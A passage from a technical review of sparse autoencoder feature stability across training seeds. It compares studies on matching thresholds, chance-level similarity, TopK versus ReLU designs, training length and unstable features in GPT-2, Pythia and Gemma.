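| A4 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

When run A was compared only with run B, A4 seemed to exist only in run A, but run D has it too. The average rate is 56%, which is also the average of the shared fractions for the four runs (75%, 50%, 75% and 25%). The individual rates are more informative than the average, because an average of 56% could equally describe a dictionary in which 56% of features always recur and the rest never do.

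### Is 0.7 a sensible threshold?

The choice of threshold matters less if few pairs lie near it. Paulo and Belrose found two clusters of features, one with close counterparts in the other run and one with unrelated partners. EleutherAI chose a threshold of 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the features whose encoder and decoder weights match different partners.

Song and colleagues tested whether features with similar directions also have similar meanings. They had a language model describe both features in a pair and rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, and the highest band is too broad to show whether 0.7 is a better cutoff than 0.6 or 0.8. Still, the results suggest that two features with a high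 cosine similarity usually respond to much the same thing.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a feature has a true reappearance rate of 0.7, or a 70% chance of a match in any new run. If an evaluator trains two more SAEs, the chance of a match in both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the feature would look perfectly stable in about half of such tests. With eight new SAEs instead of two, the chance of a match in all of them is 0.7⁸, or about 6%.

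The opposite mistake is to treat a feature that rarely recurs as unique to the first SAE. A feature with a true match rate of 0.3 has no match in either of two new runs 49% of the time. With eight runs, this falls to 6%. But a feature with a rate of 0.1 still has no match in any of eight runs 43% of the time, so eight runs aren't enough to distinguish features that rarely recur from those that never do.

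Demanding a match in every run becomes too strict as the number of runs grows. A feature with a rate of 0.95 fails to match in at least one of eight runs 34% of the time. It is better to estimate the rate and give its uncertainty. With N other runs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{N}},$$

which for a rate of 0.7 is 0.32 with two runs, 0.16 with eight and 0.05 with the 95 that Gerasimov and colleagues had. How many features get the wrong label also depends on how many have middling rates. In their main experiment there were relatively few.

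Estimating average stability over the whole dictionary takes far fewer runs than estimating it for one feature, because the errors for thousands of features partly cancel. Song and colleagues say two or three runs were enough for a stable average PW-MCC. Two runs are therefore a reasonable minimum for comparing designs, but a poor basis for calling any one feature stable.

Nine runs make 36 pairs, but these provide less evidence than 36 independent comparisons would, because each run appears in eight pairs and one odd run can affect eight scores. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore treats pairwise scores as dependent. A simple precaution is to leave out one run at a time and see how much the average changes.

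### What Paulo and Belrose found

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens for each SAE. A feed-forward layer processes each token separately and adds its result to the main channel. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule for matching features, two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The version published at ICLR in 2026 has the same main figures as the January 2025 preprint.

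EleutherAI's blog post reports 53% for what looks like the same experiment, with the same rule. The difference of 11 percentage points is a reason to give little weight to small gaps between studies.

With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in an average run had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would have gone unmatched in all eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how often they recur. Some of the 35% could still turn up in a tenth or twentieth run, but when Paulo and Belrose fitted a curve to the falling share of unmatched features, the best fit levelled off above zero.

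For Llama 3.1 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30%. The language model was larger, but so was the dictionary, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Experiments that changed one setting at a time are more helpful:

- Larger dictionaries had a smaller fraction of shared features.
- A higher k also reduced the fraction.
- Longer training increased it.
- On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs did. Gated SAEs use separate calculations to decide whether a feature is active and how strongly.
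- The fraction was nearly constant across the middle layers of Pythia-160M and lower in the early layers and the last one.

Dictionary size may explain why earlier studies reported more stable features. Paulo and Belrose mention two that found over 90% of features shared between runs on GPT-2, but both used smaller SAEs with ReLU.

Some of the features without a match had good explanations. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activated it, then use the description to guess which of 200 new passages would also activate it. Half of the passages did, so random guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72.

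One feature, described as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and was described as single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its contrast, but most features with low similarity had low or average scores. Features that recurred in more runs had better scores on average. Even so, a good explanation does not guarantee that a feature will recur, and a single training run probably misses some features that people could understand.

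### Why Song and colleagues report a much higher number

Song and colleagues compared seven SAE designs on the main channel of Pythia-160M after layer 8, with three seeds each. TopK had the highest PW-MCC, at 0.82. BatchTopK had 0.77, Gated 0.74, Matryoshka 0.63, JumpReLU 0.49 and the standard ReLU design 0.47. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, with two seeds, TopK again had the highest score, at 0.79.

A PW-MCC of 0.82 doesn't mean that 82% of features recur, so comparing it with a shared fraction of 42% doesn't show that one team found twice as much stability as the other. Unmatched features add their partial similarities to the PW-MCC average but count as zero in a shared fraction.

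The published details allow a rough estimate of the shared fraction, here the fraction of feature pairs with a similarity above 0.7. For one pair of TopK runs, Song and colleagues report that 13,640 of about 16,384 feature pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so at most 83% can be above 0.7. The lower limit comes from the average similarity, a PW-MCC of 0.82, which means that all the similarities add up to about 13,400. The 2,743 weaker pairs can contribute at most about 1,200 of this, so the other 13,640 must average at least 0.89. Since no similarity exceeds 1, at most about 36% of these 13,640 pairs can be below 0.7. The shared fraction is therefore between 53% and 83%, based on decoder directions alone.

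Paulo and Belrose's result can also be converted to an average similarity. In their experiment, similarity averaged 0.72 for features whose encoder and decoder weights matched the same partner, and 0.33 for the rest. The strict rule requires the same partner, so at least 42% of features belong to the first group, and the overall average must lie between 0.49 and 0.72. This average includes encoder similarity, so it is not quite a PW-MCC, but it suggests that the choice of metric accounts for a good part of the apparent gap. A difference of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 in average similarity remains.

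Dictionary size and sparsity probably explain some of that. Song and colleagues used half as many features on Pythia-160M, and their best TopK SAE had a k of 20, the lowest they tried. Paulo and Belrose found that a smaller dictionary and a lower k both increase overlap. But size alone can't be decisive, since the Gemma SAEs had 65,536 features and TopK still reached 0.79.

Selection also raises the reported consistency. Song and colleagues trained each design at several sparsity settings and reported the setting with the highest PW-MCC. That is a fair way to show that high consistency is attainable, which was their stated aim, but it doesn't show how stable a typical SAE is.

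The effect of training length is harder to judge. Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens as Song and colleagues, but their SAEs had only half as many updates (about 122,000, compared with 244,000) because they processed about 65,000 tokens per update rather than 2,048. The extra tokens should have helped their score, but if the number of updates matters more, training length favours Song and colleagues. Liu found in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* that similarity between runs can keep rising long after reconstruction has levelled off, so training length could matter a good deal.

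The teams also used different parts of the model. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributes to the remaining gap.

An average of 0.82 also doesn't show how much similarity varies within the dictionary. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, the 127 features that fired least often had an average similarity of 0.51, and the 33 that fired most often had an average of 0.96. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the most frequent features recurred most reliably, but many features without a match fired more often than features that recurred in every run.

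### Is TopK more stable or less?

No difference in metric or dictionary size resolves the disagreement about TopK, because each team compared designs within its own set-up and they got opposite rankings. Results from other teams mostly favour the ReLU design with an L1 penalty:

| Study | Model | Measure | ReLU with L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | PW-MCC | 0.47 | 0.82 |
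| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | PW-MCC | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Features matched in at least 95% of other runs | 81% | 52% |
| Delisle and Tan | Pythia-160M | Top 50 features matched | 96.5% | 9% |
| Delisle and Tan | Gemma-2-2B | Top 50 features matched | 97% | 80.5% |

Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more stable than TopK at similar sparsity. They suggest that training can settle on different solutions more easily with TopK because its cut-off is abrupt, so a tiny change can switch a feature on or off. Song and colleagues instead expect TopK to be stable because the uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries applies to it, at least under ideal conditions.

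Delisle and Tan found ReLU ahead on both models that Song and colleagues used, so the choice of language model is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, their figures cover only the 50 most important features, and TopK's very low score on Pythia-160M comes largely from the tiles that share one dominant direction.

Dead features are a more promising explanation. Song and colleagues include every feature in PW-MCC and report that many features in their standard SAEs were dead or almost never fired. If 40% of a dictionary were dead, with an average similarity of 0.1, and the living features averaged 0.72, the PW-MCC would be 0.47, the same as the standard SAE's score on Pythia-160M. With these invented numbers, the dictionary would get a low score even though its living features were fairly stable. Delisle and Tan leave dead features out, and Gerasimov and colleagues use an extra loss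 term to revive them.

The tuning may also have put the standard design at a disadvantage. Its best result on Pythia-160M came at the strongest sparsity penalty in the search, so an even stronger one might have done better. On Gemma-2-2B, the best penalty was in the middle of the range and the score was still only 0.57, so the limited search range can't fully explain the design's low scores.

Reconstruction error complicates the choice between the designs. At about 62 active features, Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAE explained 83.3% of the variance, compared with 89.2% for TopK at 64. Within TopK, raising k from 32 to 80 increased explained variance from 86.2% to 90.2%, but the share of features that recurred in nearly every run fell from 62% to 50%. Of these TopK SAEs, the one with the best reconstruction was the least stable.

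The 2025 preprint of Song and colleagues' paper made the conflict harder to notice because it attributed the 30% overlap on Llama to standard SAEs, when Paulo and Belrose had measured it on TopK SAEs. The published version no longer specifies the type of SAE.

A next step that takes little compute would be to recompute both designs' scores from the existing SAEs, leaving out dead features and matching L0 as closely as possible. If ReLU then scored higher on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the disagreement would mostly be about which features to count. If TopK still scored higher, the next thing to test would be differences in the training recipe.

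## Comparing stability with chance and training for long enough

Two dictionaries of random directions have an average similarity well above zero, so evaluators need to compare a stability score with the score expected by chance. This matters most for SAEs with little training, which can already reconstruct activations about as well as they ever will even though their features resemble those of a second run no more than random directions would.

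### Why unrelated dictionaries don't score zero

MMCS and PW-MCC give scores above zero even when the features are random directions. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually almost at right angles, but these metrics use each feature's most similar partner among thousands of candidates, which is closer than a typical random pair.

To estimate how similar the best one is, take a feature with direction $u$ and draw a random direction $v$, both of length 1. Their cosine similarity is the coordinate of $v$ along $u$. The squares of $v$'s $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. The similarity therefore has an average of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and for large $d$ it closely follows a normal distribution. The probability that it exceeds some value $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$, leaving out a factor that matters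 less. Among $n$ random directions, about $n\,e^{-dt^2/2}$ exceed $t$, and the best one lies near the point where this count falls to one:

$$n\,e^{-dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}} .$$

The formula gives a chance level of 0.31 for 512 features in 128 dimensions, and 0.16 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a common size for GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. The chance level depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. Doubling the number of features in the larger dictionary raises its chance level by less than 0.01.

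The missing factor makes the formula's values slightly too high. A post on an early SAE project, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, derives the exact distribution from the fact that the best of $n$ draws is below $t$ only if all $n$ are. This gives averages of about 0.27 and 0.14 instead of 0.31 and 0.16. Liu derived a chance level that came within 0.03% of the values for actual random dictionaries.

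The easiest way to get an accurate chance level is to generate two random dictionaries and run the same matching code on them. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, does this with the one-to-one pairing it uses for its real dictionaries. The matching rule has to be the same because one-to-one pairing lowers the chance level and ignoring the sign of the similarity raises it.

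Chance-level similarity also shows up in real SAEs. The post compared a dictionary of 1,024 features with one of 8,192, both trained on 128-dimensional activations from a tiny language model. The distribution of best-match similarities had one peak near 1 and another near 0.3. Below 0.5, it was almost the same as for random dictionaries, so most features without a match were about as similar to their closest counterparts as random features would be.

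### What this means for averages and thresholds

Suppose a share $q$ of features recur exactly and the rest are only as similar as chance, at a level $c$. The average similarity $S$ is then $q + (1-q)c$, which gives

$$q = \frac{S-c}{1-c} .$$

If the chance similarity $c$ is 0.3, an average similarity of 0.65 could mean that half of the features recur perfectly and the other half are unrelated. Real features also have intermediate similarities, so $q$ is best read as a rescaled score, where 0 means chance and 1 means identical dictionaries. An MMCS of 0.5 becomes a $q$ of 0.32 for the dictionary with 512 features and 0.42 for the one with 16,384.

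The shared fraction needs no such correction in these cases. In 128 dimensions, the probability that any of the 512 × 512 random pairs reaches 0.7 is below one in 100 million, and in 768 dimensions it is far smaller. But in toy data with 16 features in eight dimensions, as in Song and colleagues' simplest experiment, about a quarter of random directions would have a match at 0.7.

### Rotating one dictionary

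Random directions are spread evenly, but learned features may crowd together. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, use a control that preserves the crowding. They randomly rotate one of the two dictionaries, which leaves every angle within that dictionary unchanged but destroys any correspondence with the other.

They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M and found that features with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to recur. Both measures depend on how densely the directions are packed, so crowding alone might have produced this result. If it had, crowding would also have predicted which features came closest to a match in a rotated dictionary. Instead, its AUROC, the probability of ranking a random stable feature above a random unstable one, fell from about 0.82 to 0.50, which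 is no better than guessing. No feature had a match at 0.7 after rotation.

A full rotation can still set the chance level too low. Suppose every feature in both dictionaries has a component of 0.5 along one common direction, such as a dominant principal component. Any two features then have a similarity of about 0.25. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a feature's best match would average about 0.36 even if the dictionaries had nothing else in common. Rotating one dictionary turns its common direction away from the other's, so the estimated chance level drops well below 0.36. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the common direction fixed and rotating only the remaining dimensions.

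The chance level also rises if both dictionaries occupy the same limited part of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable features in GPT-2 SAEs effectively fill only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable features. Using 60% of 768 in the formula raises the chance level from 0.16 to 0.21. This increase is too small to affect the 0.7 threshold, but it could matter for an average similarity of 0.25.

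Lim and colleagues also tested whether a threshold of 0.7 was too strict for their least stable SAEs, which had 256 active features. They replaced it with the 95th percentile of a chance distribution for each setting. The share of features with a match rose from at most 4.4% to at most 15%, while SAEs with 64 or 128 active features had at least 65.7%, so the choice of threshold explains little of the difference. Some of the additional matches must also be accidental, because this threshold lets through about 5% of unrelated features by design.

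### Reconstruction levels off first

Liu measured how stability develops during SAE training, using the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The SAEs' reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the MMCS between seeds was still indistinguishable from chance at that point. For TopK SAEs, MMCS kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level.

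The chance level was therefore about 0.30, and the rescaled score was about 0.61. An evaluator could easily have missed the rise. If MMCS went from 0.30 at epoch 20 to 0.73 at epoch 1,000, the average rise was only 0.002 every five epochs, which looks like a plateau, but 0.08 for each doubling of the training time.

Liu found the same separation in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For one layer of the largest model, Liu varied the dictionary size from 1.3 to 10 times the activations' effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions they use. With enough training, dictionaries of every size reached a stability of 4.3 to 4.7 times chance, even those above the size at which dictionaries had seemed to become unstable. Comparing dictionary sizes after short training can therefore make slow learning look like permanent instability.

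These multiples of chance are hard to compare across models. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, so the largest dictionary had at most 10,240 features and a chance level of about 0.12. Multiplying by 4.7 gives an MMCS of at most about 0.6, which is lower than the small transformer's 0.73 even though the multiple of chance is nearly twice as high. The rescaled score avoids this problem because it has the same maximum for every model.

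An ICML 2026 workshop paper has appeared under two titles, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* and *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*. In its experiments with limited computing time and SAEs trained on stored activations, reconstruction could appear finished while decoder similarity was within 1.5% of chance. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but agreement on when features were active and how they affected the model lagged behind.

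Matching decoder directions can't reveal this lag. An evaluator can check for it by running both SAEs on the same held-out tokens and correlating the activity of matched features. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 for their stable features at 64 and 128 active features, and at most 0.03 for the second-best matches. So activity can also end up in close agreement, at least for features that recur in every run.

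### A false peak from resetting dead features

Some training procedures reset dead features by giving them new weights. In Liu's experiments, resetting made MMCS jump to 0.888 at epoch 10, before reconstruction had levelled off. The score then fell below that of SAEs trained without resetting. Someone comparing the two procedures at epoch 10 would have picked the one that ended up less stable.

Liu attributes the peak to training dynamics rather than learned structure. A likely mechanism is resetting, which often points dead features towards activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. Early in training, two runs on the same data may reconstruct the same activations badly, and so reset many features to nearly the same directions. Later training moves those features apart.

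Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, describe a similar artefact in Archetypal SAEs, which tie their directions to the training data. They attribute the reported stability to every run starting from the same cluster centres. Evaluators can check for both problems by measuring similarity before training, right after each reset, and much later. If similarity is already high before training, the runs probably share something besides their data.

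### Does this hold when each activation is used once?

Reusing stored activations could distort the results in either direction. Consider a feature that is active on one token in 100,000. A stored set of a million tokens contains about ten examples of it, and 1,000 epochs would show the SAE each example 1,000 times. A single pass through 500 million tokens would provide about 5,000 different examples. Two runs on the stored set may eventually agree on a direction that fits the ten examples but would not recur on new text. A short single pass, however, may not give either run enough updates to settle.

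*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on larger single-pass runs, which use each activation once. It compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. For Gemma-2-2B, it counts strict matches by Paulo and Belrose's rule and, more loosely, all features whose encoder and decoder matched the same partner.

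| Training tokens | Same partner, BatchTopK | Strict match, BatchTopK | Same partner, ReLU | Strict match, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction changed much less. One ReLU SAE recovered 99.3% of Gemma's loss after 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million, although it had over 1,200 active features per token, which makes good reconstruction easy.

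The BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens also shows why above-chance similarity is not enough to establish stability. Its decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.454 to their partners in the reference SAE, more than five times the chance level of about 0.08, but only 2.2% of its features had a strict match.

The experiment probably measures how far a short run is from the end of a long one, because the two runs seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of possible indices, this would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. A different seed might give even fewer matches. The gains may come from more updates as well as more data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of updates fixed, but 5 million activations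 used once in batches of 2,048 allow only about 2,400 updates, compared with 244,000 for the full run.

Stability also increased with longer training in runs that varied the seed. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training in runs of up to 8 billion tokens, and Lim and colleagues' SAEs with 64 or 128 active features became more stable as training went on. High agreement doesn't require repeating data. On Pythia-410M, Lim and colleagues reached an average best similarity of 0.75, about six times chance, with 500 million tokens of streamed text. They suspect that using the same data order for every seed helped.

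So the order seems to carry over, with reconstruction levelling off before the features settle. Liu's ratio of more than 50 between the two times can't be assumed to hold for other models. An epoch on a tiny arithmetic task has no fixed equivalent in tokens of ordinary text, and nobody has tracked agreement between seeds until it clearly levelled off in a single-pass run on a very large model.

### When to stop training

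An evaluator who wants stable features should judge whether training has run long enough by agreement between seeds rather than by reconstruction loss. One workable procedure is to train with three seeds, save a checkpoint of each run at 1, 2, 4 and 8 times some initial number of tokens, and at each checkpoint compute the rescaled similarity and the share of live features that have a match. Training can stop when another doubling improves these scores by less than they vary between pairs of runs and the activity of matched features has also levelled off. Doublings are better than equal intervals because slow progress can look flat over a short interval.

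The learning rate can create a false plateau. Many schedules reduce it towards the end of training, as Ghosh and colleagues' does for the last 20%, and the features then stop changing because the updates are tiny. With such schedules, comparing complete runs of different lengths is safer than comparing checkpoints from one run.

If three large runs are too expensive, a single run can still show that training is too short. The evaluator matches the features at the halfway point with those at the end, and if many have changed, the dictionary hasn't settled. Passing this test is weaker evidence, since a run may settle on a solution that runs with other seeds wouldn't reach.

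More training doesn't always help. In Song and colleagues' simplest synthetic test, the standard SAE's stability and recovery both peaked at about 0.72 and then fell. Stopping at that peak would have been right, but Liu's peak at epoch 10 was an artefact. Recovery can't be measured on a real model, so agreement in held-out activity is the best available way to tell a real peak from an artefact.

Comparisons between SAE designs also need the whole training curve. Brzozowski and Chung force each feature's encoder and decoder weights to have a dot product of 1, and they plot MMCS throughout training on Gemma-2-2B. Their TopK SAEs had higher MMCS than standard ones from early in training. But they trained on 50 million tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs for the same model were still far from their final features at that point. The new design may therefore produce a more stable dictionary,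 or it may only reach the same stability sooner.

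## What it means when a feature does not recur

A feature with no match in a second training run may be noise, but the second run may also have represented the same thing differently. The best evidence comes from GPT-2, where roughly a tenth of the features in a TopK SAE almost never recur. Their individual directions change with the seed, but as a group they point into much the same region of activation space in every run.

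### Four readings of an unmatched feature

Suppose run A has a feature for the phrase "make sure" and run B has no match for it. A low cosine similarity does not explain why, but other measurements on run B can help. In the last row of the table, a basis is a set of directions that can be combined to give every point in a region.

| Reading | What an evaluator would find in run B |
|---|---|
| The feature is noise from run A's starting weights | Run B reconstructs the same tokens just as well, and no group of its features covers the direction better than chance |
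| The feature is real, but run B had no room for it | Run B reconstructs these tokens unusually badly, and improves if the evaluator adds the feature |
| Run B divides the concept more finely or more coarsely | One broader feature is active on these tokens and on others, or several narrower features share them out |
| Run B has a different basis for the same region | Run B reconstructs these tokens well, and a group of its features covers the direction |

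Runs can also learn different features because training stopped too early. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish this from the case where the training objective has several equally good solutions, which more training would not fix.

### Adding the missing feature to the other SAE

The most direct test for a lack of room is to add the feature to the other SAE and see whether the error falls. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. Let $e$ be run B's error on a token, $d$ the direction of the added feature and $a$ its value. With $d$ of length 1, the new squared error is

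$$\lVert e - a\,d\rVert^2 = \lVert e\rVert^2 - 2a\,(e\cdot d) + a^2 .$$

This is lower than before if $e\cdot d$ is greater than $a/2$, meaning run B's reconstruction was missing more than half of the feature's contribution.

The algebra also gives a reason for the usual matching threshold. Suppose the activation is exactly $a\,d$ and run B's only relevant feature has a cosine similarity of $c$ with $d$. Its best reconstruction falls short by $a(1-c^2)$ along $d$, so the added feature helps only if $c$ is below 0.71. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask called their threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, but noted that added features stopped helping at about that value.

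One study compared ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 with 768 and 1,536 features. The larger SAE had 657 features without a match in the smaller one, and 628 of these lowered the smaller SAE's reconstruction error when added one at a time. Adding all 657 lowered it by almost 10%. Of the 879 features with a match, 598 raised the error when added, because the smaller SAE already represented most of what they contributed.

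"Make sure" was one of the unmatched features. The smaller SAE had no good substitute for it. Its squared error was 0.59 higher on tokens where the feature was active than on other tokens, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

The same test would work on two SAEs of equal size with different seeds. Leask and colleagues would have had few unmatched features to test, since they found matches for 94% of features between their ReLU SAEs of equal size, but TopK SAEs would provide more. A fall in error is not conclusive, though. An L1 penalty makes an SAE understate feature values, so an extra feature can lower the error just by making up some of the shortfall. That may be why 281 of the matched features also lowered the error.

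### Features that split and merge

A small SAE may have one feature for a concept that a larger SAE divides among several. For example, Bussmann and Leask found a weekday feature in an SAE with 768 features and separate features for individual days in one with 49,152. The weekday feature's direction was close to the average of the day features' directions.

Whether such a split counts as a match depends on how similar the narrower features are to one another. If seven directions all have a cosine similarity of $\rho$ with each other, each has this similarity to their average:

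$$\cos(\text{average},\,\text{day}) = \sqrt{\frac{1+6\rho}{7}} .$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ the result is 0.76, so every day matches the weekday feature. With $\rho = 0.3$ it is 0.63, and all seven days look like new features even though the smaller SAE has a weekday feature. Comparing when the features are active would reveal the connection, because the weekday feature should be active wherever one of the day features is.

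Larger SAEs also merge features. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can represent each colour and each shape, but needs two active features for a blue square. An SAE with nine features can represent each combination with a single active feature. Sparsity therefore favours the combinations, even if the language model represents colour and shape separately.

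To look for merged features, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the 49,152-feature SAE. It reconstructed each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features and explained 55% of the variance. A feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts are clearly informative, but they leave a large share of the variance, 45%, unexplained.

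Two runs of the same size could also differ in these ways, for instance if one split up the weekdays and the other the months. A related effect is feature absorption, in which a specific feature such as "lion" replaces a general one such as "starts with L" on the tokens where both apply. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason different seeds produce different features, because longer training increases absorption but made their runs more alike.

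### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each has 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on a billion tokens. The team calls a feature stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it has a match in at most 5%.

The distribution of reappearance rates has a peak at each end. About 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable, and the other 38% were in between. Another count in the same paper, for the same layer and dictionary size, gives 45% stable and 8% unstable. Since the average rate over all features is about 75%, the 38% in between must recur in roughly 60% of runs on average. The comparisons between stable and unstable features exclude this middle group.

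Too little training explains only some of the instability. When the team increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

If the main problem were a lack of room, larger dictionaries should have fewer unstable features. The results are mixed:

| Share of unstable features | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
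|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

Limited dictionary size may explain much of the instability in GPT-2's fourth layer, but it doesn't explain the instability in settings where larger dictionaries were less stable. The largest Pythia SAE may have needed more training.

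Stable and unstable features also tend to respond to different kinds of text. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the features and kept the descriptions that predicted activity well. Typical unstable features were active on words starting with "Tor" or containing "cran", while typical stable ones responded to "no longer" or to expressions of purpose such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Given 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 classified another 100 as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

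The change is abrupt, since "phrase" already appeared in 20.5% of descriptions of features that recurred in 5% to 10% of runs. The features that almost never recur therefore seem to be a distinct group. Some of their descriptions list unrelated fragments, such as words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of". English has far more word beginnings than an SAE has features available for them, so SAEs from different runs may group them differently.

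A feature with a good description may still be noise. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also had features with high description scores, but very few of their features were stable.

### What happens without the unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much the unstable features matter by setting randomly chosen features to zero. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so they zeroed four unstable features for every stable one. Four unstable features together have about 1.6 times as many activations as one stable feature, so this design, if anything, exaggerates the importance of the unstable group.

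Removing unstable features hardly changed the explained variance and had only a modest effect on next-token loss. Removing a far smaller number of stable features worsened both measures much more.

Part of the gap between stable and unstable features probably comes from the size of their values. Stable features reach high values more often, and the squared error from removing a feature grows roughly with the square of its value, so one activation at 10 counts about as much as a hundred at 1. The experiment shows that unstable features contribute little on average, though a real feature for a rare word beginning could also contribute little on average.

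Random draws can also miss exceptions such as Delisle and Tan's tiles, which rarely recur, though removing them can do great damage. Both teams' results can be right because tiles are so few.

### Different features in the same region

If unstable features were leftovers from random starting weights, they should point in unrelated directions in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they do not. One piece of evidence is the effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of directions really uses:

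$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Here $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the matrix of directions, divided by the sum of all the singular values. Directions spread evenly over $m$ dimensions have an effective rank of $m$. By this measure, unstable features fill about 60% of GPT-2's dimensions and stable ones about 80%. The paper calls the unstable region "lower-rank", but it still takes up about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions.

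Unstable features also occupy a similar region from run to run. The dimensions that best capture one run's unstable features captured nearly as much of another run's unstable features as that run's own best dimensions did. This overlap is meaningful only when the number of dimensions is small, because even 450 dimensions chosen at random would capture 59% of any set of directions.

A classifier learned to distinguish one run's unstable features from all its other features by their directions alone, and it worked almost as well on a different run. Its F1 score reached 0.73 for features that never recurred and 0.67 for those that recurred in up to 10% of runs. Calling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2. The unstable features therefore occupy a recognisable part of the space, which is hard to explain if they are pure noise.

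Removing the region from the activations and training a new SAE would test whether the region causes the instability. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* did this in Gemma-2-2B for dense features, which it defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features when their subspace was removed, but not when the subspace of an equal number of ordinary features was removed. Removing 450 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions would destroy most of the activation, so researchers would first have to find a smaller core of the region to remove.

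### A synthetic version of the same pattern

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether sharing a region is enough to make features unstable. They built 32-dimensional activations from 100 true features, 80 in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. The learned versions of the 80 general features recurred in nearly every run and closely matched the true features. The learned versions of the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25 and matched the true features poorly.

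The team's explanation is that SAEs can rotate or mix features within the plane without losing much, but this can't fully explain the result of this experiment. At a threshold of 0.7, a random direction in a plane has about a 25% chance of matching another, so it would match at least one of 20 random directions in the other run 99.7% of the time. The learned features must therefore lie partly outside the plane or cluster around a few directions within it. The explanation is more plausible for GPT-2 than for the toy data, because two random bases in a region with hundreds of dimensions would have almost no matches.

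The true features in the plane were still there to find. The team selected activations $h$ that contained one of them and on which the SAE used one unstable feature, with contribution $\hat g$. If the SAE gets everything else right, adding $\hat g$ back to its error gives the true feature $g$:

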